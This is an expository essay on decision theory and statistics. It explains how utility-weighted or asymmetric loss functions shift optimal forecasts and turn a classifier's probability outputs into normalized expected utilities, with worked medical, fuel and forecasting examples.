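# Weighting errors of belief by their consequences: how inference under a utility-weighted loss comes to resemble maximising utility

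## Beliefs, utilities and the cost of being wrong

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It uses probabilities to describe how likely each possible state of the world is, and numbers called utilities to describe how good each result would be. In the standard account, an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) first works out the probabilities as accurately as its evidence allows, and uses the utilities only when it has to act.

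Statisticians and engineers do not always keep to that order. A hospital that trains a program to find pneumonia on chest X-rays knows that missing a case is far worse than raising a false alarm, and it can build that difference into the penalty used to train the program. The program's outputs still look like probabilities, but they now reflect some of the hospital's priorities as well as the facts about the patient. How far these outputs are still beliefs, rather than something closer to preferences, depends on the details of the penalty.

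### A patient, a scan and a decision

The pneumonia case comes from *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that missing a case is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Suppose a doctor using this weighting believes, after seeing a scan, that a patient has a 5% probability of having pneumonia.

An agent's *world model* is its representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. Usually it is a set of probabilities:

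P(outcome | evidence, action)

The bar means "given": this is the chance of an outcome, given what the agent has seen and what it does. The doctor's world model can be very small. Suppose that 1% of the patients who come for a scan have pneumonia, and that a certain shadow appears in 52% of those who have it and in 10% of those who do not. When the shadow appears, Bayes' theorem turns these figures into a *posterior*, the probabilities an agent holds after taking its evidence into account. With y for the patient's state, x for the scan and q for the posterior,

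q(y) = P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

For pneumonia that comes to 0.0052 / (0.0052 + 0.099), which is just under 5%.

A *utility function* assigns a number u(a, y) to each pair of an action a and a state y, according to how good the result is by the agent's goals. If a correct decision counts as zero, then u(send home, pneumonia) = −99 and u(treat, no pneumonia) = −1. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities, with each one counted in proportion to its probability:

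EU(a) = Σ q(y) · u(a, y), summing over the states y

Treating this patient incurs a loss of 1 if there is no pneumonia, which has a probability of 95%, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Sending the patient home incurs a loss of 99 if there is pneumonia, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95. The doctor should treat, even though the patient very probably does not have pneumonia. If q is the posterior probability of pneumonia, the two expected losses are equal when 99q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1%. Every patient with a posterior above 1% should get the treatment.

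Autor and colleagues write the same trade-off as gains rather than costs, with 99 for finding a case, 1 for clearing a healthy patient and 0 for a mistake. Treating then has an expected utility of 4.95 and sending the patient home 0.95, so the gap is 4, as before. Adding a fixed amount to the utility of every action in a given state cannot change which action is best, as long as the action does not affect the state. That holds here because treatment does not alter whether the patient had pneumonia on the day of the scan.

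### Measuring an error of belief

Suppose the doctor misjudges the scan and holds some probability p where the evidence supports q. *Regret* is the utility lost by acting on the wrong belief:

R(p, q) = max EU(a) − EU(a(p))

where a(p) is the action that would be best if p were right, and both expected utilities use the correct q. A doctor who believed 0.5% would send the patient home and lose 4.95 − 0.95 = 4. A doctor who believed 60% would be badly wrong about the patient and lose nothing, because the treatment would go ahead anyway. All that matters for this decision is which side of 1% the belief falls on. When it falls on the wrong side the regret is the distance between 100q and 1, so a mistake about a borderline patient, with a posterior of 1.1%, costs only 0.1.

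Regret is what the doctor ultimately cares about, but it is a poor teacher. A program that learns by small adjustments to its predictions gets almost no guidance from it, since a small change in a prediction nearly always leaves the action as it was, and the regret with it. Machine learning therefore mostly relies on smoother penalties. A *loss function* ℓ(p, y) is a number for each pair of report and truth, stating how heavily that error counts. The usual one for sorting cases into classes is *log loss*:

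ℓ(p, y) = −log p(y)

With natural logarithms, a forecaster who reports 5% for pneumonia loses 3.00 if the patient turns out to have it and 0.05 if not. Averaged over the posterior, the expected loss is 0.20, and no other report can bring it lower. What a different report adds to that minimum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

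It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. For the patient with a 5% posterior, KL divergence and regret give quite different verdicts on the same mistakes:

| Reported probability of pneumonia | KL divergence from the posterior | Action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.07 | send home | 4 |
| 2% | 0.02 | treat | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | treat | 0 |
| 60% | 0.70 | treat | 0 |

The 60% report is ten times as bad as the 0.5% report under log loss, but only the 0.5% report harms the patient. Such mismatches are the main argument for weighting errors by their consequences.

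The doctor who believes 60% loses nothing by it in this decision but may in the next. For a drug with serious side effects, giving it wrongly and withholding it wrongly might each carry a loss of 1. The drug is then worth giving only when pneumonia is more likely than not. The doctor who believes 60% gives it, and if the true posterior is 5%, the regret is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A doctor who has the posterior right can handle both decisions just by changing the threshold.

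This is one reason why forecasters care about penalties that reward accuracy for its own sake. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the observation really comes, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well. They count high scores as good. Most of the later literature has turned the sign round so that low scores are good, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, adding that the rules should then perhaps go by the name of loss functions. With low scores as the good ones, a proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the reported probabilities are the agent's real ones:

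Σ q(y) · ℓ(q, y) ≤ Σ q(y) · ℓ(p, y) for every report p

and it is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Log loss passes, because the difference between the two sides is the KL divergence. Squared error passes too.

Many natural-looking penalties are not proper. One example is the absolute error, the distance between the reported probability p and the truth, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. At a posterior of 5% its expected value is 0.05 + 0.9p, which is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster minimising it would report that pneumonia was impossible, and a doctor who took the forecast at face value would send the patient home. The cost of the doctor's own action, used as a loss for the report behind that action, is proper, since nobody does better on average than by acting on the real posterior. It is not strictly proper, because reports of 2% and 60% do just as well.

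### The division of labour between probability and loss

The modern form of the split goes back to Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated statistics as a choice among decisions and introduced a "weight function" for the loss from making a given decision when a given distribution is the true one. According to Jaynes's *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Wald had hoped for a foundation free of the supposed mistakes of Bayes and Laplace, but his mathematics led back to Bayes' theorem as the only consistent way of using information to reach a decision. Once the statistician has fixed the loss, the data and the probability of such data under each hypothesis, only the prior probabilities (those held before the data) can settle the choice among admissible decisions, meaning those for which no rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Leonard Savage's 1954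 book started instead from a person's preferences among acts, and derived that person's probabilities and utilities from axioms about those preferences. Jaynes, a physicist, objected that this let people with the same information hold different priors, which he thought a plain inconsistency. His objection concerned priors only. In *Decision theory, historical background* (2003), a chapter of his posthumous textbook, he observes that probability theory alone does not fix the critical levels at which a reasoner should switch from one decision to another. Those levels, such as the doctor's 1%, also depend on value judgments. In the same chapter he says that people with similar priors get along, while people with similar loss functions want the same things and so compete for them. The essay *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* objects that this is true only of selfish goals,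 since agents who want the same thing for the world have no reason to fight over it. A commenter replies that Jaynes was writing about humans, not agents in general, which seems the better reading of him. Either way, Jaynes's view allows two people to have different losses simply because they want different things, but if they share all their evidence and still disagree about the probabilities, at least one of them is reasoning incorrectly.

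### Two places for the 99

The doctor's 99 has to enter the calculation somewhere. *Separation* means learning accurate probabilities first and applying the utilities only when choosing an action. A program trained this way minimises a strictly proper loss in which every patient counts the same. It reports 5%, and the 99 appears afterwards, in the rule that turns the report into an action:

choose the action a with the highest Σ q(y) · u(a, y)

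This is the older division of labour, and Autor and colleagues call their version of it "Ex Post Weighting".

*Embedding* means building the utilities into the loss by which the beliefs are learned. The engineer multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by 99 and leaves the other images alone:

ℓ(p, y) = −w(y) · log p(y), with w = 99 for pneumonia and w = 1 otherwise

This is a *utility-weighted loss*, a prediction loss multiplied by weights taken from the utility at stake. It is also an *asymmetric loss*, one that penalises errors in one direction more than errors of the same size in the other. Autor and colleagues call the method "Weighted Training" and note that engineers can get the same effect by resampling the data, for instance by showing the program each pneumonia image 99 times as often as before. Resampling makes it easier to see why utilities and probabilities might be interchangeable.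 Extra copies of an image affect the program just as extra patients would, so it learns as it would in a hospital where pneumonia really was that much more common. An outsider can't always tell what the weights are for by looking at them. Autor and colleagues point out that a ratio of 99 to 1 could reflect the harm of a missed case or merely correct for the rarity of pneumonia in the training images.

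Under embedding, the best report for the patient is about 84% instead of 5%, and the rule for acting is to pick whichever state has the higher number. Under this rule, the doctor treats this patient and every other patient whose posterior is above 1%, and nobody else. The two routes therefore agree on every decision, provided the program reaches the minimum of its loss and the factor of 99 is applied only once. A doctor who mistook the weighted reports for ordinary probabilities and applied the 1% threshold to them would in effect count a missed case as 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm, and would treat anyone with a posterior above roughly 1 in 9,800.

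Separation produces a 5% that anybody can use, including the doctor with the dangerous drug, while the 84% suits only one weighting of errors. Someone who knows the weights may still be able to undo them. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) does this for a pneumonia detector trained with class weights, transforming its scores back into calibrated ones (scores that match the observed frequencies). Embedding might help a program that cannot learn everything. If the program has to be inaccurate somewhere, it would seem sensible to let the consequences of its errors guide what it learns. Autor and colleagues doubt this, and separation did better in their own X-ray experiments.

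How embedding changes the meaning of the number matters more here than which route performs better. The 84% is the expected utility of treating, 4.95, divided by the total for both options, 4.95 + 0.95. It is not an estimate of how often such patients have pneumonia. The program has only minimised prediction error, yet its reports rank the doctor's actions as expected utility would. The general question is which weightings make forming beliefs work like pursuing a goal, and which just leave the agent with worse beliefs.

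## How unequal error costs shift the best estimate

The doctor had only two states to tell apart, but most forecasts are about a quantity, such as next year's growth rate or the number of hours before a ship runs out of fuel. The forecaster has to summarise the whole posterior as one number, and the best number depends on the loss from errors of each size and direction.

### Four losses and their best estimates

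Let y be the unknown quantity, q its posterior and m the estimate. The best m minimises the expected loss. Under squared error, the expected loss is Σ q(y) · (m − y)², and its slope with respect to m is 2(m − Σ q(y) · y). The slope is zero when m = Σ q(y) · y, the posterior mean.

Under absolute error, |m − y|, raising the estimate m slightly increases the error if y is below m and reduces it by the same amount if y is above m. The expected error is lowest when y is equally likely to be above or below m, so the best estimate is the median. If y is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, the best estimate is 4, the mean, under squared error and 2 under absolute error.

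Neither loss treats overestimates differently from underestimates. Suppose instead that each unit of overestimate costs c_over and each unit of underestimate costs c_under. Raising m a little now adds c_over in the cases where y lies below m and saves c_under in the cases where it lies above. These balance when

P(y < m) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

The best estimate is therefore a quantile of the posterior, the value with a given share of the probability below it. Economists call this loss "lin-lin" because it is linear on both sides. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, write the share below the estimate as α, so the best forecast is the α-quantile. Equal costs give α = 0.5, which is the median again. If overestimates are nine times as costly as underestimates, α is 0.1.

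Costs need not rise in a straight line. A captain who overestimates the remaining fuel by half an hour may need a tow into harbour, while one who is wrong by four hours could be adrift far out at sea. LINEX loss, short for linear-exponential, suits such cases. The economist Hal Varian proposed it in the mid-1970s in a paper on real estate assessment, for a volume in honour of Leonard Savage, and Arnold Zellner took it up in 1986. With a > 0 it penalises overestimates more:

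ℓ(m, y) = exp(a(m − y)) − a(m − y) − 1

At a = 1, an overestimate of 2 costs 4.39 and an underestimate of 2 costs 1.14. For errors of 4 the costs are 49.60 and 3.02. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

a · exp(am) · E[exp(−ay)] − a = 0, so m = −(1/a) · log E[exp(−ay)]

where E is the average over the posterior. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ², E[exp(−ay)] = exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2), and the best estimate comes to

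m = μ − aσ²/2

The best estimate shifts from the posterior mean by −aσ²/2. Suppose the captain's posterior for the remaining fuel is normal, with a mean of 20 hours and a standard deviation of 2. With a = 1, the best estimate is 18 hours, 2 below the mean. Reporting the mean would more than triple the expected loss, from 2.00 to 6.39.

The table gives the captain's best estimate under each loss as the posterior narrows around 20.

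| Loss | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Absolute error | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lin-lin, overestimates nine times as costly | 17.44 | 18.72 | 19.36 |
| LINEX, a = 1 | 18 | 19.5 | 19.88 |

Both shifts shrink to zero as the uncertainty does, but at different rates. Halving σ halves the lin-lin shift and cuts the LINEX shift to a quarter. This is because LINEX loss is nearly symmetric for small errors, where it is close to a²(m − y)²/2, while lin-lin loss keeps its nine-to-one ratio however small the error. A captain who knew exactly how long the fuel would last would report that number under all four loss functions.

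### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

The doctor's 1% threshold is one case of a rule for any yes-or-no decision. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and c_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed case). If q is the posterior probability that the right answer is yes, saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − q) · c_FP and saying no has an expected cost of q · c_FN. Saying yes is at least as good whenever

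q ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Gans (2026) states the rule in this general form in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. The doctor's costs of 1 and 99 give 1/100, as before.

A lin-lin estimate amounts to applying this threshold repeatedly. For each number of hours, the captain can ask whether the fuel will last longer. Wrongly answering yes carries a loss of 9 and wrongly answering no a loss of 1, so a yes needs a probability of at least 9/10. The answer is yes up to 17.44 hours, the 10% quantile of the posterior. The losses come from what people do with the estimate, and Gans credits Clive Granger and Mark Machina with showing how a decision problem induces a loss on forecasts.

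### A biased estimate from an unbiased belief

The captain who says the fuel will last 18 hours would still give a 50% probability that it will last more than 20, which is what the evidence supports, so the lower estimate doesn't reflect pessimism about fuel. A second captain with the same evidence, for whom underestimates are worse than overestimates, would say 22 hours. Their estimates differ by four hours, but their posteriors are identical, so neither is reasoning badly, even by Jaynes's standards.

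Over many voyages, the fuel would last two hours longer on average than the first captain had estimated. An observer who mistook the estimate of 18 hours for the captain's honest expectation would conclude that the captain could not learn from experience. If unequal costs explain the bias, a better fuel gauge should shrink it, because the shift depends on the captain's uncertainty. But a captain who had the size of the tank wrong might keep making the same error with any gauge.

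### Working back from errors to costs

Economists ran into this problem when they tested whether professional forecasters are rational. The standard test assumes squared error, under which a rational forecaster's errors should average zero and should not correlate with anything the forecaster knew at the time. Many forecasters fail it. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, approach the matter from the other end. They allow a whole family of losses and ask which member of it, if any, would make the observed forecasts rational. With e = y − m as the error,

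ℓ = α · |e|^p if the forecast is too low, and (1 − α) · |e|^p if it is too high

The exponent p is 1 for lin-lin loss and 2 for "quad-quad" loss, which is squared error with different weights for forecasts above and below the outcome. When α is below 0.5, forecasts above the outcome get the larger weight.

In the lin-lin case, the simplest estimate of α is the share of forecasts that turned out too high, since a rational forecaster picks the quantile that makes this share equal to α. The 2002 draft, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of government budget balances in the G7 countries. For Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, 15 or 17 of the IMF's 20 current-year forecasts overstated the deficit, which gives an α of 0.25 or 0.15. If the IMF's forecasters were rational, they must have treated forecasting too small a deficit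 as at least three times as bad as forecasting too large a one. For Canada, they more often forecast too high a balance, which gives an α of 0.65.

Some value of α will fit any one-sided record, so a fit alone proves very little. The economist can test the explanation using other facts that the forecaster knew, such as last year's deficit or last year's error. If α reflects a fixed ratio of costs, forecasts should be too high equally often after large deficits and after small ones. If the share of forecasts that are too high varies with something the forecaster knew, no single α fits, and the forecaster failed to use that information fully. Elliott and colleagues counted 36 rejections of rationality at the 5% level when they assumed equal costs and only seven when they let α vary. They urge caution, however, because each series had about 20 observations.

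Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied a larger set of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects quarterly predictions for the American economy. They examined predictions of growth in nominal output by the 108 participants who had taken part for at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 forecast too little growth on average. The standard test, which assumes squared error, rejected rationality for 29 of the 108 at the 5% level. Under quad-quad loss with α left free, two versions of the test rejected it for 7 and 5 forecasters, about as many as chance alone would produce. Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the loss from forecasting too much growth is one and a half times the loss from forecasting too little by the same amount, a modest asymmetry.

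Another survey lists its forecasters' employers. Academics, who have less reason to shade a forecast, had values of α closer to 0.5 than forecasters in industry and banking did. At the looser 10% level, the standard test rejected rationality with equal costs for none of the six academics, one of the twelve industry forecasters and six of the fifteen bankers. We would expect this pattern if unequal costs caused the bias, though the sample of 33 forecasters is small.

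With so few forecasts per person, a test that allows for unequal costs has low statistical power, so it would often fail to detect someone who really was ignoring information. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this, and also show that the effects of an asymmetric loss and a real mistake can cancel out, allowing a forecaster to pass the standard test. No one observed the costs themselves, either. The survey does not specify what participants should aim for, and some may report a median or the most likely value, or may be trying to impress clients. The results make unequal costs a plausible explanation of forecasters' biases, but confirming it would take data on what the errors cost them.

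### Costly mistakes and natural selection

People and animals also err more often in one direction than the other. *Error management theory*, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, offers an evolutionary explanation. Where one kind of mistake has consistently been more harmful than another, selection favours traits that make it rarer, even if total mistakes increase. Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply the idea to many human biases, including those in judging when an approaching object will arrive and in predicting one's own social future. Ducking too early wastes a little effort, but ducking too late could cause serious injury, so a tendency to duck early may be a sign of good design.

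McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, accept the engineering principle and illustrate it with a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from wheat. A farmer who minds losing wheat more than keeping chaff will turn the blower down, even though this leaves more errors overall. McKay and Efferson object, however, to what error management theory concludes about the mind. The theory is supposed to explain *cognitive* biases, which they define as beliefs that depart systematically from the Bayesian posterior, but the evidence for it is often a *behavioural* bias, in which one type of error outnumbers another. Unequal error costs are enough to produce a behavioural bias in someone whose beliefs are perfectly accurate.

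Their example is a man in a singles bar who has to decide whether to approach a woman. If he approaches and she is not interested, he gets slapped. If he hangs back and she is interested, he loses a chance that matters more to him than a slap. Let z be the cost of a missed chance divided by the cost of a slap. Ignoring random slips in his choices, he should approach whenever the probability that she is receptive is above 1/(1 + z). This is the same threshold as the doctor's, and it is 1% when z is 99. If z is 99 and he knows that exactly 2% of women are receptive, he will approach every woman he meets and 98% of them will slap him. He has no false belief about his chances, though he might look deluded. A much smaller z can also change his behaviour a lot, since the threshold falls from 50% to 20% as z goes from 1 to 4, and by only another 19 percentage points as z goes from 4 to 99.

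An observer can also infer little from the man's behaviour about how he arrived at it. McKay and Efferson add to the model his belief about whether one error is worse than the other at all. A slap on the red carpet at the Academy Awards, for example, might be as bad as a missed chance. He will approach more often if he overrates a woman's interest, overrates the value of a chance, or becomes surer that he is somewhere a slap would do him little harm. Infinitely many combinations of the three would lead to the same behaviour, including some in which he underrates her interest.

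Despite this objection, McKay and Efferson point out that error management theory adds more than an evolutionary story to expected utility theory when something prevents an organism from forming Bayesian beliefs. A distorted belief can then be adaptive because of the behaviour it produces. Constraints on the rule for acting could have a similar effect. Suppose the man can only follow the rule "approach if she is more likely interested than not". With a correct belief of 2%, he would stay in his seat. Multiplying the probability that she is interested by 99 and rescaling turns 2% into 67%, so he approaches, as he would with an accurate belief and a 1% threshold. In effect, selection would have put the factor of 99 into his beliefs because it could not put it into his rule for acting. But his 67%, like the X-ray program's 84%, would be a liability in any other decision, such as a bet with a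 friend.

Haselton and Buss had already made a stronger claim for distorted beliefs, arguing that a false belief may produce adaptive behaviour more effectively than a cautious policy. That could be right for some decisions, but it depends on facts about brains that we cannot learn from error counts alone, such as how easily evolution can adjust a threshold compared with a belief.

In a later study with the economist Ernst Fehr, *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020), the critics combined a model of how beliefs spread through a population with a behavioural experiment. Both supported the view that the costs people currently face affect their choices directly, leading them to make more of the less serious errors to avoid the more serious ones. In the model, an inherited cognitive bias could also distort beliefs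 and then behaviour, but beliefs often still moved in the right direction unless the bias was strong. Efferson and colleagues conclude that the effects of biased cognition on behaviour may sometimes be hard to detect. On this evidence, unequal costs are the safer explanation for errors that fall mostly on one side, and a claim that the beliefs themselves are distorted needs further support.

### Deciding what to believe

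In motivated reasoning, what people want affects what they believe. Psychologists still disagree about how much this happens. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) models this mathematically by treating belief as a choice. The title refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is worthwhile even if the probability that God exists is small, because the reward if God exists would be infinite.

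The model has two stages, both unconscious. First, the mind works out a posterior for each hypothesis by Bayes' theorem. It then assigns a value V(A, H) to accepting hypothesis A when hypothesis H is true. This value covers every incentive the person expects from accepting A, and the expected value of accepting A is

V(A) = Σ P(H | evidence) · V(A, H), summing over the hypotheses H

The hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the person's conscious belief. Their confidence in it is its expected value minus the second-highest expected value.

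Rigoli's main example is a person deciding whether climate change is real or a hoax. In one illustration, accepting climate change is worth 2 whether or not it is real, and accepting the hoax story is worth 8 if it is true. Suppose that accepting the hoax story is worth 0 if it is false, and that the probability of climate change given the evidence is 70%. Accepting climate change then has an expected value of 2, while accepting the hoax story has an expected value of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the person sincerely believes the hoax story, with a confidence of 0.4. The person would accept climate change only if its posterior probability were above 75%. The cost threshold is the same, since wrongly accepting climate change forgoes 6, wrongly accepting the hoax story forgoes 2, and 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. On this model, the chief executive of an oil company should need more evidence than most people, because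 accepting climate change and acting on it would mean losing profitable business.

Rigoli argues that the model fits both experiments on how unequal losses affect probability judgments and the finding that people favour evidence for what they already think. However, the model is meant to clarify the idea of motivated reasoning and does not establish how common it is. Oddly, the model also measures "confidence" in units of value, so multiplying every V by ten would make the person ten times as confident on the same evidence.

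McKay and Efferson's distinction applies here too. The person unconsciously holds an accurate posterior of 70%, and the unequal payoffs bias only which hypothesis they accept. Rigoli calls this a biased belief because he reserves the word "belief" for conscious states. Someone who used the word for the unconscious posterior would say that the person believes the truth and has decided to think otherwise. It is also unclear why the mind would need to deceive itself if the payoffs came only from actions, since the oil executive could keep an accurate belief and go on drilling.

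Economists have modelled chosen beliefs since the 1980s, and they differ on why a belief has value. Maier and König (2016), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Belief Updating*, describe several models in which beliefs are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. In George Akerlof and William Dickens's 1982 model, workers in dangerous jobs want to feel less afraid of accidents. In Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's 2005 model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, which gives them a reason to overrate the chances. In Maier and König's own model, a belief has value only through the actions it leads to. People weigh the expected utility of those actions, calculated with the correct posterior, against the regret they would feel in cases where their old belief would have served them better.

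The Monty Hall problem illustrates this effect. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, yet many people stay with their first choice, even after plenty of practice. In the model, a contestant who dreads giving up the winning door adopts a belief that justifies staying. If the host accidentally reveals the prize, the contestant believes what they see, because dread can affect the belief only while the prize's location is uncertain.

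A critic could say that such a contestant believes the right odds and stays put out of the same dread. Maier and König reply that the two accounts lead to different predictions about information. They argue that a model in which only the action is distorted cannot explain why people sometimes ignore free information, whereas people who expect to process news badly may have reason to avoid it. In the experiments they cite on traits such as intelligence and attractiveness, people who were confident of good news tended to want the information, and less confident people tended to avoid it. The man in the bar, with his accurate 2% estimate and unequal losses, would accept any free information about who was interested, since it could only help him avoid some of the slaps.

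## How weighting a loss by utility turns probabilities into expected utilities

With weights of 99 and 1, the X-ray program reported a probability of 84% when its posterior was 5%. The man in the bar needed the same factor of 99 to go from 2% to 67% and leave his seat. Both figures come from one formula, which follows from log loss in a few lines.

### The best report under weighted log loss

Let w(y) be a positive weight for each outcome y. An agent with posterior q who reports p has an expected loss of

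−Σ q(y) · w(y) · log p(y)

The products w(y) · q(y) need not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Let Z be their total, and divide each of them by it:

r(y) = w(y) · q(y) / Z, where Z = Σ w(y) · q(y)

The expected loss is now Z times −Σ r(y) · log p(y), the ordinary expected log loss of a forecaster whose posterior is r. Z does not depend on the report, so it does not affect which report is best. Since log loss is strictly proper, the agent minimises its expected loss only by reporting r. This r is the *weighted report*, the probabilities that minimise a utility-weighted loss. Multiplying a distribution by weights and rescaling it to sum to one, which turns q into r here, is called *tilting*.

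For the patient, the products are 4.95 and 0.95, so pneumonia's share of the total is 4.95/5.90, or 84%. Resampling gives the same share. Of 100 patients with this scan, 5 have pneumonia, and 99 copies of each of their images make 495 pneumonia images, alongside 95 images from the other patients.

Gans shows that with weights w₁ for yes and w₀ for no, the report is at least one half whenever q ≥ w₀/(w₀ + w₁). For the doctor this threshold is the familiar 1%, and in general it equals the cost threshold if the weights are in the same ratio as the costs of a missed case and a false alarm. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 990 and 10 would also produce a report of 84%, because the extra factor of ten cancels when the products are divided by their total.

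### From outcomes to options

In the X-ray example, each option matches one outcome: treating the patient is right if they have pneumonia, and sending them home is right if they don't. In most decisions, options and outcomes don't match one to one. Suppose the doctor can also keep the patient in for observation, which is nearly as good as treatment if they have pneumonia and a mild nuisance if they don't.

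| Utility | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 99 | 0 |
| Observe | 80 | 0.6 |
| Send home | 0 | 1 |

The program now reports three numbers that sum to one, one for each option. Autor and colleagues start from an ordinary "base" loss ℓ(p, a), which penalises a report p for giving too low a number to option a, and weight it by the utility of each option in the true state:

L(p, y) = Σ u(a, y) · ℓ(p, a), summing over the options a

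If the base loss is log loss, a patient with pneumonia adds −99 · log p(treat) − 80 · log p(observe) to the total. The loss is therefore large when a report assigns little probability to the options that would have helped this patient. Class weighting is the special case in which only one option has any utility in each state.

Their main theorem makes three assumptions. The base loss is strictly proper, no utility is negative, and in every state at least one option has positive utility. Then, for any posterior q, exactly one report minimises the expected loss:

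p(a) = EU(a) / Σ EU(b), summing over all options b

The proof changes the order of a sum. The expected loss of a report p is

Σ q(y) · [ Σ u(a, y) · ℓ(p, a) ] = Σ ℓ(p, a) · [ Σ q(y) · u(a, y) ] = Σ EU(a) · ℓ(p, a)

where the outer sum runs over states on the left and over options from the first equals sign on. Dividing by the total expected utility, a positive number that does not depend on p, leaves the best report where it was. After the division, the expression is the expected base loss of a forecaster who gives each option a probability of EU(a) / Σ EU(b). The base loss is strictly proper, so that forecaster's only best report is those same probabilities. Autor and colleagues present the theorem for classification, where the options are the classes themselves, and note that the argument works for any finite set of options.

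For the patient with a 5% posterior, treating has an expected utility of 4.95, observing 4.57 and sending home 0.95. Dividing each by their total gives reports of 47%, 44% and 9%, so the doctor treats. At a posterior of 2% the reports are 38%, 43% and 19%, so the doctor keeps the patient in for observation. With three options, the best one can have less than half the total, so the doctor picks the largest report instead of using a cutoff of one half. This works because every expected utility is divided by the same total, so the option with the largest "probability" also has the highest expected utility.

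The agent does have to pick the largest. If it chose by sampling from the two-option report, it would send the patient home 16% of the time, losing 4 in expected utility each time.

The program itself contributes little to the resemblance, as the shortness of the proof shows. The engineer supplied the utilities, and multiplying by them inside the loss has the same effect as relabelling the data. For each pneumonia image, the training set would contain 99 copies labelled "treat" and 80 labelled "observe". Autor and colleagues credit Xia and colleagues with a method of this kind from 2009, which repeats each training example in proportion to its various costs. A program trained on such a set only predicts labels that someone has assigned in proportion to how good each option would have been.

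A single weight for each state cannot always turn probabilities into expected utilities. Several older methods set each state's weight by adding up the utility lost through every possible mistake in that state, which discards the differences between mistakes. For instance, mistaking bacterial pneumonia for viral pneumonia may be a much smaller error than diagnosing neither, particularly if the two lead to similar care. A loss that uses the full table of utilities keeps that difference.

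### What the theorem needs

Strict properness ensures that only one report is best. Suppose the base loss depended only on whether the number for treating was above 1%. Reports of 30% and 84% would then score equally well, and a doctor who reported 30% and chose the option with the larger number would send the patient home. An improper base loss can also move the best report away from 84%. Under absolute error, the weighted loss for the two-option problem is 4.95 · (1 − p) + 0.95 · p, where p is the number for treating, and this is lowest at p = 100%. The action is still right, but the report would be the same for a patient with a posterior of 50%.

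The condition that no utility is negative is easy to overlook, because people often describe decisions in terms of costs. The doctor's original figures were −99 for a missed case and −1 for a false alarm, which gives expected utilities of −0.95 for treating and −4.95 for sending home. The formula turns these into 16% for treating and 84% for sending home, even though treating has the higher expected utility. Negative weights turn the log loss's penalties into rewards, so the expected loss falls without limit as either reported probability approaches zero, and the formula gives the report that maximises the expected loss instead of minimising it.

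The last condition, that something has positive utility in every state, guarantees that the total in the denominator is above zero. Autor and colleagues call this assumption innocuous, since adding a positive constant to every utility will always satisfy it and leaves the decision-maker's preferences as they were. That is correct about the preferences, but the constant does change the report. If there are n options and the engineer adds k to every utility, the report becomes

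p(a) = (EU(a) + k) / (Σ EU(b) + n · k)

The table applies this to the doctor's choice between treating and sending home, at a posterior of 5%.

| Utilities | EU of treating | EU of sending home | Report for treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 for finding a case, 1 for clearing a healthy patient | 4.95 | 0.95 | 84% |
| The same, times 10 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| The same as the first row, plus 10 | 14.95 | 10.95 | 58% |
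| Costs of −99 and −1, plus 99 | 98.05 | 94.05 | 51% |

All four rows represent the same preferences and the same evidence, and treating ranks first in each. Utilities in decision theory have no natural zero, so the doctor's beliefs and preferences determine the ranking of the options but not the 84%. The split of 84% to 16% also doesn't mean that treating is about five times as good as sending the patient home, because the same ratio is less than one and a half in the third row.

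The choice of zero also affects how large an error can be without changing the decision. An error of two percentage points makes no difference if the correct report is 84%, but it may reverse the decision if the correct report is 51%. Setting the worst option in each state to zero spreads the reports furthest apart, and this is how the costs of 99 and 1 become the gains in the first row. A larger constant moves all the reports closer to equality.

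Someone who knows the utilities can often work back to the posterior. Autor and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the table of utilities, written as a square matrix U, has an inverse. The posterior is then U⁻¹ times the report, rescaled to sum to one. For class weights, this means dividing each number by its weight and then rescaling. Dividing 84% by 99 gives 0.85%, which is 5% of the total of 0.85% + 16%. The 58% also leads back to 5%, if whoever does the calculation knows about the added 10. When U has no inverse, the lost information cannot be recovered. For example, if two strains of pneumonia have the same utilities under every option, the report will be the same however the posterior divides its probability between them.

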